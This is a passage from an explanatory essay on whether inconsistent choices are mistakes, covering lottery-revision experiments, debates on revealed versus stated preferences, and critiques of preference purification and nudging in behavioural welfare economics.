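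To check that participants weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C would choose C over A. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each of the six real rules, while about 10% accepted each opposite.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. They broke rules they had accepted no less often (30% of the time) than rules they had turned down (24%). The researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and let them change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions might count for real money.

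| Rule | Changed their choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same favourite when other options disappear | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore what two lotteries have in common, even if it changes | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never take a lottery with worse chances overall | 29% | 21% | 49% |
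| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The percentages are shares of the 468 conflicts, not of the participants. In the remaining conflicts, people made some other change. People changed their choices to fit the rule more than three times as often as they gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of these violations were mistakes by people's own standards. Savage's table illustrates the rule about what two lotteries have in common, but people violated that rule only 22 times.

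Some people may have changed their choices to fit whatever rule they were shown. When participants had accepted one of the opposite rules and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. In an online version with 500 people that tested only independence, participants changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time and to fit its opposite 31% of the time.

People who leave a conflict unchanged may not be defending it, either. In a version that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of the first conflicts they saw unchanged and 65% of the last, probably because they had grown tired. Others may not have understood the rule. It is hard to believe that nearly half the people who took a lottery with worse chances really wanted it.

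The online participants also took a test of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they gave it up (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% against 30%). This is only a correlation, but if everyone would accept independence after careful thought, we would expect careful thinkers to accept it more often.

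### Later tests

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for people who appeared many times because they had broken many rules. They found clear evidence that people were more likely to change their choices to fit a real rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules: transitivity and keeping the same favourite when other options disappear. For choosing the same way twice, hardly anyone had accepted the opposite rule, so there was little to compare. For independence, they found no reliable difference, which fits what happened in Osnabrück.

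In March 2025 they also tested the rule about disappearing options in a new online experiment with 451 people. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of this rule, compared with 7% for its opposite. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, 78% of people accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite. At least 29% must therefore have accepted both, so many participants can't have been paying much attention.

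Herweg and colleagues suspected that absurd rules make the sensible ones look better than they are. They left out the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and let people revise all the choices related to a rule, including those that didn't conflict with it. They also used lotteries that someone might have a reason to choose inconsistently, such as these two:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
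|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so Lottery 1 has better chances overall. But if the last column comes up, someone who took Lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with similar lotteries, 42% of people chose Lottery 2. They may have miscounted, but someone who hates regret could understand the numbers and still choose Lottery 2.

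Herweg and colleagues counted breaking a rule as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify only about half of the participants, of whom 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose.

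These results contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's less than they seem to. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, so their figures leave out anyone who rejected transitivity from the start and then violated it. Both teams also picked lotteries that would produce violations, and Herweg and colleagues picked ones that give people a reason to feel regret. So we can't estimate from either experiment what share of people's inconsistent choices in everyday life are mistakes. But some people correct themselves, most readily when the contradiction is simple, and others understand the rule and reject it.

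### Choosing differently on purpose

People can also be inconsistent because they like to vary their choices. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same two lotteries several times in a row, and told them that the question would repeat. Most people still gave different answers. They are unlikely to have forgotten their last choice or changed their tastes within a few seconds. Some seem to have been hedging. If only one answer will count and it is picked at random, choosing each lottery some of the time is like tossing a coin between them.

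Someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise between two options unless they are indifferent. Ana's mixed lottery is worth 0.68 to her and the bicycle 0.6, so a coin toss between them is worth 0.64, and she should take the lottery every time. If she would rather toss the coin, her choices violate independence, but they aren't slips, and an error model that treats her varied answers as noise would wrongly count a preference as a mistake.

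In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who had accepted the rule of choosing the same way each time usually corrected themselves when they broke it. But someone who likes to vary their choices would have no reason to accept that rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they couldn't detect such a preference.

### What does a correction reveal?

Suppose Ben switches from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 after seeing Savage's table. Perhaps he always cared enough about $500,000 to prefer Gamble 3, and the percentages misled him. Perhaps he had no settled view and formed one while looking at the table, much as the students with the wine may have made up a price. Or perhaps he switched only to avoid looking foolish.

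We can test whether people revise their choices out of embarrassment by including absurd rules, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, or by also letting people revise choices that don't conflict, so that an offer to revise doesn't hint at a mistake. We could also give Ben new gambles a month later, without reminding him of the table. If he was only being polite, he will probably go back to his old pattern.

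It is harder to tell whether he discovered a preference or formed a new one. To study this in a group of people, we could first use coin tosses, as in Elliott's method, to estimate what $500,000 is worth to each person on a scale where $2,500,000 is 1 and nothing is 0. Whether that value is above or below 10/11 determines which pair of gambles the person should settle on. We could then show people the conflict in their choices, randomly varying which situation comes first and which argument they read. If most people's corrections matched their earlier values, we would have good evidence that they already had utility functions and had failed to maximise them. If the corrections depended mainly on the order or the argument, people would more likely be forming new preferences. We can't tell which is true from Nielsen and Rehbeck's results, because they didn't design their experiment to show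 whether people became more or less cautious when they revised their choices.

Even a sincere correction may not show that someone has a particular utility function and failed to maximise it. Lara Buchak distinguishes two readings of "maximise expected utility", one about maximising a particular utility function and the other about having preferences that some utility function fits. Someone who accepts transitivity and regrets violating it wants to meet the second standard. They needn't have a particular function in mind, and reversing any choice in the cycle may satisfy them. They have made a mistake by their own standards, but there may be no fact about which choice was the mistake.

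### Saying one thing and doing another

Pointing out a conflict doesn't help someone who already knows about it, such as a man who says every morning that he wants to stop drinking and drinks every night. The economist Bryan Caplan suspects that many such people don't mean what they say. Scott Alexander's post *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* quotes his view that much talk about self-control reflects "social desirability bias", the tendency to say what other people approve of. Caplan imagines a man who loses his wife and children through drink, and who prefers drink to them. He won't admit it, because people feel some pity for a drunk only if he calls himself a fool. If Caplan is right, the man is getting what he wants, so his drinking isn't a mistake.

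Alexander replies that people also struggle with themselves when nobody is watching. He has privately tried techniques for overcoming procrastination, and dieters don't eat cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or they feel guilty if they do. This is good evidence that they aren't simply lying. But Alexander accepts that people may deceive themselves to be more convincing. The drinker would then consciously and sincerely want to stop, while something unconscious kept him drinking. In that case, Alexander argues, Caplan and his opponents agree about what is happening and disagree only about which preference to call real.

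Caplan and Alexander may disagree about more than that. Suppose we could secretly offer the man a pill that painlessly removed his craving. He should take it if he wants to stop drinking, and refuse if he prefers drinking to everything he has lost. Caplan similarly argues that more people would use Stickk, a website that helps people commit themselves to their goals, if they really wanted to change. Alexander answers that whatever stops people from keeping to a diet could also stop them from signing up. The pill is a fairer test, because taking it requires almost no self-control. Some people might still refuse it. In a later discussion, one commenter admitted to avoiding anti-procrastination techniques for fear that they might work.

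According to a commenter on Alexander's post, Caplan also argues that compulsive hand-washing must be a preference, because someone who does it would stop if we threatened to shoot them. Another commenter pointed out that a person with a broken foot might climb the stairs at gunpoint, and we wouldn't conclude that the foot was fine. If someone stops under threat, we can learn that they are able to stop, but not whether they were doing what they wanted before. A third commenter, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, described touching a red dish on the way out of the back door for fear that their mother would die, even though they knew the dish made no difference.

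Trusting actions over words isn't enough to settle the question, because actions can conflict too. Alexander's example is a wealthy woman who belongs to environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but drives a car that burns a lot of petrol and rarely sorts her rubbish. If she votes for the taxes and pays her membership fees, some of her actions support conservation and others work against it.

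Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, take account of morality, and feel. The economist Robin Hanson and others called this biased and said the conscious and unconscious parts of a person should reach a fair compromise. Alexander answered that we can't negotiate with something that responds only to rewards and punishments. In his view, the unconscious has urges, like a dieter's urge to eat a biscuit on the table, but no real preferences.

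This is too simple, as Alexander later conceded. A commenter pointed out that someone who craves heroin thinks up new ways to get it rather than only repeating what has worked before. Another argued that our conscious moral principles are attempts to describe unconscious reactions, and that we often drop a principle when it leads to a conclusion that feels wrong. If so, the conscious mind can be mistaken about what the person values. Asking people which side they are on doesn't help much, because the conscious side is the one that answers, as Alexander admits about his own essay.

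Some procrastination may not involve two sides. One commenter on Alexander's post compared it to a hungry rat that can reach food only by crossing an electrified floor. Suppose crossing causes 10 units of pain, and hunger causes 1 unit in the first hour, 2 in the second, and so on. A rat that crosses immediately suffers 10 units. A second rat waits until the next hour of hunger would hurt as much as the shock. It suffers 45 units from hunger, then the same 10 from the floor. Both rats want to avoid pain, but the second has a bad rule for deciding when to cross.

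We can call the delay a mistake because the rat in the example is assumed to care only about pain. A student who puts off his homework until the night before may be making the same mistake. But he may have enjoyed the afternoon he spent on the internet, and we would need to know how much he valued that before saying he should have started earlier.

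## What does it cost to treat inconsistent choosers as maximisers who err?

People who design pensions or choose medical treatments for others can't always wait to find out what someone really values. Many economists instead assume that consistent preferences lie behind a person's inconsistent choices, treat the inconsistencies as mistakes, and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". It lets economists keep measuring people's welfare by how far they get what they prefer, which is hard to do if the preferences contradict each other. But it requires economists to assume a good deal about people.

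### A dearer tariff and an unconscious patient

Suppose a household uses 3,000 units of electricity a year. One tariff costs 30p a unit, and another costs £150 a year plus 24p a unit. The first comes to £900 and the second to £870, so a household that takes the first wastes £30. Infante and colleagues, who criticise purification, accept that we can reasonably call this a mistake. The household can check the sum and will probably agree. We can therefore criticise the choice by the household's own standard and measure the loss.

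Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to offer this kind of help much more widely. In *Nudge* (2008), they propose steering people towards better decisions without removing any options, and say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent is overruling the child rather than correcting a mistake. A policy-maker who can describe our choices as mistakes seems more to be helping us than overruling us.

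Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker went further in 2001, with a method for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments, but they don't fit expected utility. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the doctor first fits prospect theory to the answers. She then keeps the patient's utilities, but replaces the decision weights with the real probabilities and removes the extra weight on losses.

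As a simplified example that leaves out losses, suppose the patient said that living with her illness would be exactly as good as a treatment with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, her answer seems to give living with the illness a utility of 0.8. But if her other answers show that she weights chances as Eva does, so that an 80% chance counts as only 0.6, then living with the illness has a utility of 0.6 for her.

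A surgeon offers the patient an operation with a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. Its expected utility of 0.7 is higher than 0.6, so a doctor using this method would go ahead. But the patient's own answer implies that she would refuse any operation with less than an 80% chance of success. If she misjudges the odds, as Eva does, the doctor has saved her from a mistake. But she may be like Felix, who understands the odds and cares about more than the average result. In that case, the doctor has exposed her to a risk of death against her wishes.

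Bleichrodt and his colleagues would rather ask patients in interviews to reconsider their conflicting answers. They offer the correction for cases where this isn't possible, and they admit that "the very existence of true underlying preferences" is controversial.

### SuperReasoner goes to the cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever the staff display most prominently. The manager has to put something at the front, and she can't give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because their choices depend on what she puts there. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should choose the display that makes the customers best off. To identify it, she needs to know what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

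This advice helps the manager only if her customers' latent preferences are complete, at least for the food on the counter, and independent of context. If they are incomplete, there may be no answer to whether a customer would rather have cake or fruit. And if customers' latent preferences changed with the display, as their choices do, she still couldn't use them to decide how to arrange the food.

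Infante and colleagues test this with Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. They imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information in every publication and database. Otherwise he is just like Joe, with the same tastes and feelings. They ask whether he would choose the same food wherever the staff put it.

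He might not, if he thinks of "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options. Suppose instead he agrees that the position of the food shouldn't matter. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still has to weigh health against enjoyment. If there were a formula for this, he could calculate the answer instantly. Infante and colleagues know of no argument in economics or decision theory that such a formula must exist.

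If nothing in SuperReasoner's tastes settles the choice between cake and fruit, he has no preference between them, which is different from being indifferent. If he were indifferent, a small discount on the fruit would always make him take it, but if he has no preference, it might not. He still has to eat, and he feels the same urge as Joe to take whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he would break by doing so. His choices could therefore depend on the display as much as Joe's do, without any mistake on his part.

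Joe could still have a latent preference. Perhaps he takes the cake only because he hasn't noticed the fruit, or because he has forgotten that he is allergic to cream. SuperReasoner would then choose the same food every time, and the manager could learn something from that choice. But we would need evidence of this about Joe, because his inconsistency alone doesn't show that removing his limitations would make him consistent.

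### Is there a rational agent inside?

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but the shell introduces bad information, errors in reasoning and failures to carry out decisions. Economists who purify preferences don't believe that people are literally like this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *‘On the Econ within’*, a later reply to Hausman, that by the "inner rational agent" they mean only an assumed capacity to form consistent preferences by reasoning without error.

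Even this capacity needs some evidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. We can explain why Joe takes the cake on Monday and the fruit on Tuesday by saying that he gives more weight to the attractions of whatever catches his attention. Adding that one way of dividing his attention is correct doesn't improve the explanation.

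In a model by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, shoppers give extra weight to whichever feature of a product stands out, such as an unusually low price. The economists assume that each shopper has a fixed set of weights that express what the product is really worth to them, and that the extra weight is a distortion. But the equations would predict the same purchases if we didn't call the fixed weights the shopper's true values.

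Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with Kahneman's System 2, the slow, reflective part of our thinking, and the shell with System 1, the fast, automatic part. They reply that System 2 evolved later and mainly helps System 1 with difficult problems. We have no reason to expect that it could run our lives by itself, or that it has a complete set of preferences of its own. Muehlhauser's proposal about a hidden utility function in the model-based system had a similar problem.

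Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents, but denies that purification needs them. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and so he would be better off choosing fruit.

Infante and colleagues answer by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and his looks, but also about small pleasures. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but thinks there is a place for spontaneity too. When he is hungry and the cake is in front of him, he decides that this is an occasion for cake. Later, looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he had to eat fruit. To say that Joe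 at the mirror is right, we need a correct way to weigh all these things, and Infante and colleagues think this brings back the inner rational agent. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when we ask.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on regret alone. But some people wish they could stop eating cake even while they are eating it. If Joe said the same thing at the counter and at the mirror, his opinion of the cake wouldn't depend on context, and we would have much better evidence that he was making a mistake. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) suggests another standard for cases like Joe's, based on the preferences that express a person's values and the plans that person sticks to. If Joe has committed himself to eating healthily, we could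 judge his lunch by that commitment. The article accepts that preferences of this kind don't apply to every choice, and if Joe also values spontaneity, he may not have planned his lunches at all.

### Coherence without an inner agent

A later defence of purification distinguishes procedural rationality, which is reasoning correctly, from structural rationality, which is having beliefs, intentions and preferences that fit together, however one came by them. The inner rational agent is supposed to be a process inside Joe that reasons correctly, but we can define his purified preferences without such a process. They are the preferences he would have if his attitudes fitted together and otherwise stayed as close as possible to what they are now.

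Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he has to choose fruit to do so, and knows that the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake anyway. These attitudes don't fit together, but they would if he intended to take the fruit instead. A friend could point this out to him even if nothing in Joe's brain had already worked it out.

This definition resembles Lara Buchak's proposal about the closest consistent preferences. The complaint that purification has no basis in psychology does not apply to it, because it is not a claim about how Joe's mind works.

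But if purified preferences are only the ones Joe would have, it is less clear why anyone should satisfy them. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents this as a dilemma. If latent preferences are real states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their better judgement. That is hard to believe of people with Allais preferences, who don't usually feel that they lacked willpower. If latent preferences are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. Someone who already knew everything in every library might not want to read, but that doesn't show that reading is a waste of time for other people.

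Hausman and Michael McPherson's view may avoid this problem. They think people's preferences can be good evidence of what makes their lives go well, if those preferences are well informed, free of rational flaws and about the person's own welfare, but that satisfying them isn't itself what makes a life go well. The preferences of a more coherent Joe might then be evidence of what is good for the real Joe, even though he doesn't share them. Other philosophers still argue for a closer link between preferences and welfare. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends theories that define welfare as the satisfaction of informed preferences, and answers several objections, including the one from inner rational agents.

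### Filling the gaps

Joe could also make his attitudes fit together by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Either way he would change one intention, so, as with Ben, we can't choose between the two by counting changes. A defender of purification can break the tie by pointing out that health is usually good for people. This seems sensible, but it relies on a general opinion about health, and not only on what Joe prefers.

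Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that this sort of problem is common. Suppose Lena is choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful, with a short commute. The other is large and close to nature, but has a long commute and tacky fittings. She chooses the first after a terrible journey home, and the second when the estate agent's office is full of pictures of woods. Even if a rational person would have a definite preference between the flats, it doesn't follow that there is a particular preference Lena ought to have. Similarly, if a theatre requires everyone to pick a seat, we can't work out from that rule which seat is hers. Until she makes up her mind, there may be no fact about which flat is better by her own standards.

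Vague desires cause the same trouble. Suppose Lena wants a tasteful flat and doesn't care about degrees of tastefulness. Replacing one ornate golden door handle can't turn a tasteless flat into a tasteful one. So in a series of a hundred flats, each with one golden handle fewer than the last, she should be indifferent between any two adjacent flats. Yet she may strictly prefer the hundredth flat to the first, in which case her indifference isn't transitive. We could make her consistent by deciding that flats become tasteful at the 43rd, but her desires give no reason to draw the line there rather than at the 44th.

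Some philosophers argue that a rational person has to settle on consistent preferences anyway, to avoid losing money in a series of bad trades. SuperReasoner might therefore toss a coin, choose fruit and stick to it. Thoma agrees with Infante and colleagues that this wouldn't help the cafeteria manager. She can't know how the coin would have landed. Even if she could, she would be holding Joe to a preference he has never had, because he hasn't tossed the coin.

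Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of methods like Bleichrodt's. Suppose an economist's model of unemployment assigns every worker one home. Some real workers have two homes and others have none, so she has to make some arbitrary decisions to fit them into the model. She hasn't discovered where these people truly live. A doctor could likewise use the corrected utilities as a workable summary of a patient's conflicting answers, without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences.

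The doctor would then be more honest, but purification would lose much of its appeal. She could no longer say that the patient was wrong to want an 80% chance, only that the patient's answers didn't fit the model. She would also need a separate reason for letting the model decide whether to operate.

### Which departures count as errors?

We can easily present a judgement about how people should choose as a discovery about their errors. Infante and colleagues think we do this when we apply Bleichrodt's method to the Allais gambles. Prospect theory explains Ben's preferences by giving the step from a 99% chance to certainty more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. The method then corrects the weights, as if Ben had misjudged the probabilities. But the experimenter has told him the probabilities, and if we asked him how likely he was to win nothing in Gamble 2, he would say 1%.

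So Ben chooses as if he had false beliefs, but he doesn't have them. We could call his choices mistaken because they depart from expected utility, but that is a view about how people ought to deal with risk, and his choices are no evidence for it. Hausman doesn't defend the method against this criticism and, according to Infante and colleagues, rejects it as "question-begging".

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's method assumes less. Suppose a gambler has just seen a fair coin land heads five times, and would rather have $10 if the next toss is tails than $10 if it is heads. The prize is the same either way, so if all he wants is the money, he must think tails is more likely. We can check this belief against how often fair coins land tails after five heads. The gambler has made a mistake whether he is cautious or reckless, and whatever he plans to spend the money on. We do have to assume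 he doesn't simply enjoy betting on tails, but most gamblers would probably accept that assumption.

Oprea's mirrors are similar, since anyone who wants money should value a certain $22.50 at $22.50. In both cases, we can find the error because we know enough about what the person wants. When we don't, removing the bias is much harder. Hausman suggests measuring preferences in conditions that present the options "without bias". Infante and colleagues answer with preference reversals, where neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method. Even if we have some reason to distrust the prices there, we may have no reason to distrust either method the next time two disagree.

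### Who decides?

If a policy-maker should satisfy people's preferences except where they are mistaken, whoever writes the list of mistakes has a lot of power. Hausman's examples of flaws that distort preferences include overconfidence, inattention, inertia, addiction and conformity. Most people would accept that addiction is a flaw, but conformity is more doubtful. A teenager who wants the same shoes as her friends may be giving in to pressure, or she may enjoy belonging to the group. An official who decides that it is pressure can disregard her wish for the shoes and still claim to respect her preferences.

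Hausman is more cautious about using this power than Thaler and Sunstein. With Brynn Welch, he argued in 2010 that nudges can reduce people's control over their choices even when they benefit people, because a nudge exploits a weakness in how people decide. They contrast this with rational persuasion, which leaves people free to judge the reasons. Infante and colleagues think even this objection assumes an inner rational agent. Attention and habit are part of how real people choose, so if their influence takes control away from "the individual", the individual must be something separate from the rest of the person's psychology.

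Thoma raises a simpler worry. Economists who don't want to be paternalistic accept people's goals even when they think the goals are bad, but many would overrule people who choose a poor way of reaching their goals. If we respect someone's judgement about what to aim for, it isn't obvious why we should stop respecting it when they decide how to get there. Perhaps we should respect both judgements, if we respect people's choices because everyone has a right to run their own life.

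It helps if the person can explain their choice. An adviser who thinks a household is on the wrong tariff can show them the two bills, and the household can reply that they are staying with the more expensive supplier because a cousin works there. The unconscious patient can't explain why she wanted an 80% chance, so nobody can correct the doctor if the doctor mistakes a Felix for an Eva.

### Four axioms that conflict

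*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which describes itself as an impossibility result, sets out four axioms behind the ways in which economists infer welfare from choices. In rough terms, they are these:

- Normative individualism: what is better for someone depends on their own choices. If Joe would choose cake over fruit in every context, cake is better for him. If he would never choose it, it can't be.
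- Behavioural context-independence: people make the same choice in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for someone doesn't change with the context.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever someone chooses in a context is better for them in that context.

If people made the same choice in every context, the axioms would not conflict, and we could infer people's welfare from their choices, as traditional welfare economics does. But Joe breaks the second axiom, so the last two contradict each other. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when the cake is at the front and fruit is better when the fruit is at the front, but normative context-independence requires the same food to be better both times.

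Economists who purify preferences keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Joe chooses cake in some contexts and fruit in others, so these economists need to know which food is better. Normative individualism doesn't settle that, and context-independence allows either answer. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* concludes that there may be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones.

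The cautious "may" is right, because the contradiction between the two axioms doesn't show that Joe has no true preference. In particular cases, we can still use other evidence, such as the prices of the tariffs. But we can't find true preferences by applying one rule for everyone to inconsistent choices alone. Applying the axioms also requires us to know what counts as context. If we decided that the position of the cake mattered to Joe, his choices would no longer break the second axiom.

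Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, conclude that economists should say openly which values they rely on. They think normative individualism is the most desirable one to keep, and show that economists may violate it by deciding in advance what welfare is. For example, a health official who defines the fruit as better will violate it if Joe takes the cake wherever the staff put it. Bleichrodt's method might violate it too. If the patient would refuse a 70% chance however the doctor put the question, normative individualism implies that refusing is better for her, but the corrected utilities favour the operation.

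Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose replacing consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle, "consumer autonomy", which is meant to respect people's choices while allowing that they may be mistaken. Anyone who uses it still needs an account of which choices are errors. But if economists state that account separately from their measurements, other people can accept the measurements and dispute the values.

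### Leaving the gaps open

In 2007 and 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to measure welfare without assuming that people have a complete ranking. Under their method, we first discard any choices we can clearly identify as mistakes. We then say that one option is better for someone than another only if they never choose the second when the first is available. If they choose differently in different contexts, we don't rank the two options.

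Suppose the cafeteria also sells stale biscuits, and Joe never takes one when he could have cake or fruit. We can conclude that cake and fruit are both better for him than biscuits, but we can't tell which of the two is better. The manager learns that she should stop buying biscuits, but not whether to put cake or fruit at the front.

The results can still be informative when money is involved. Suppose a typical student in the mug experiment would value the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. In either role, she would rather have the mug than $2, and would rather have $10 than the mug, so paying $10 for it would be a mistake. We can't rank the mug against $5, so we can't say whether paying $5 for it would be a mistake.

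What we infer about a person's preferences depends heavily on which choices we discard. Bernheim later proposed two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information they had, and they would otherwise have chosen something else. A household that has both price lists but wrongly believes the more expensive tariff is cheaper meets both conditions. If we can't show a misunderstanding, we have to accept the choice. Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who always takes the holiday he will enjoy least. His choices are consistent, so this method could rank that holiday as the best one for him.

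Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, objects that Bernheim and Rangel still look for preferences that don't depend on context, even if they don't find a complete set. Why should only the choices that reveal such preferences count? Thoma answers without assuming an inner rational agent. She starts from people's more basic desires, such as Joe's desires for health and pleasure, which may be too vague to settle how much health is worth how much pleasure. Unless we have evidence of a misunderstanding, we should presume that each of his choices reflects an acceptable way of weighing them. If he takes the cake in one context and the fruit in another, both are acceptable. If he never takes the biscuit, it is probably worse on every acceptable weighing.

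On Thoma's view, as with Elliott's sets of utility functions, people can still make mistakes, by choosing an option that serves their desires worse than another would, however we weigh those desires. But many inconsistent choices that economists would call errors are not errors on this view.

The economist Michael Mandler has also argued that people with incomplete preferences can choose sensibly even though no single ranking fits their choices. Suppose a student can't say whether she would rather have a mug or $5, so she keeps whichever she already has, the mug when she is a seller and the money when she is a chooser who starts with it. Nobody could exploit her through a series of bad trades, because she swaps only for something she clearly prefers, but an economist who expects a complete ranking will see a contradiction in her choices. Infante and colleagues give a simpler example of someone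 who never swaps anything. No ranking fits her behaviour, and nobody can take money from her through trades, although she will miss some good bargains.

Sugden would rank menus instead of options. His "opportunity criterion" counts someone as better off whenever they keep all their old options and gain at least one more. By this standard, a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit is better for Joe than one that sells only fruit, whether or not he would buy the cake today. Sugden thinks economists should address their advice to citizens rather than to a benevolent policy-maker. Joe may know that his choices depend on the display and still want other people to respect them.

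This avoids having to discover what Joe really prefers, but it leaves many questions unsettled. If one cafeteria sells cake and soup and another sells fruit and soup, neither menu contains the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them. It also doesn't help the manager decide where to put the cake, because the menu is the same either way. And if an energy company adds twenty confusing tariffs to its list, all more expensive than the old ones, the criterion by itself counts this as an improvement. A household that then picks one of the new tariffs by accident pays more, even though it has more opportunity than before. To call this a mistake, we have to go back to assuming that the household wanted to pay less.
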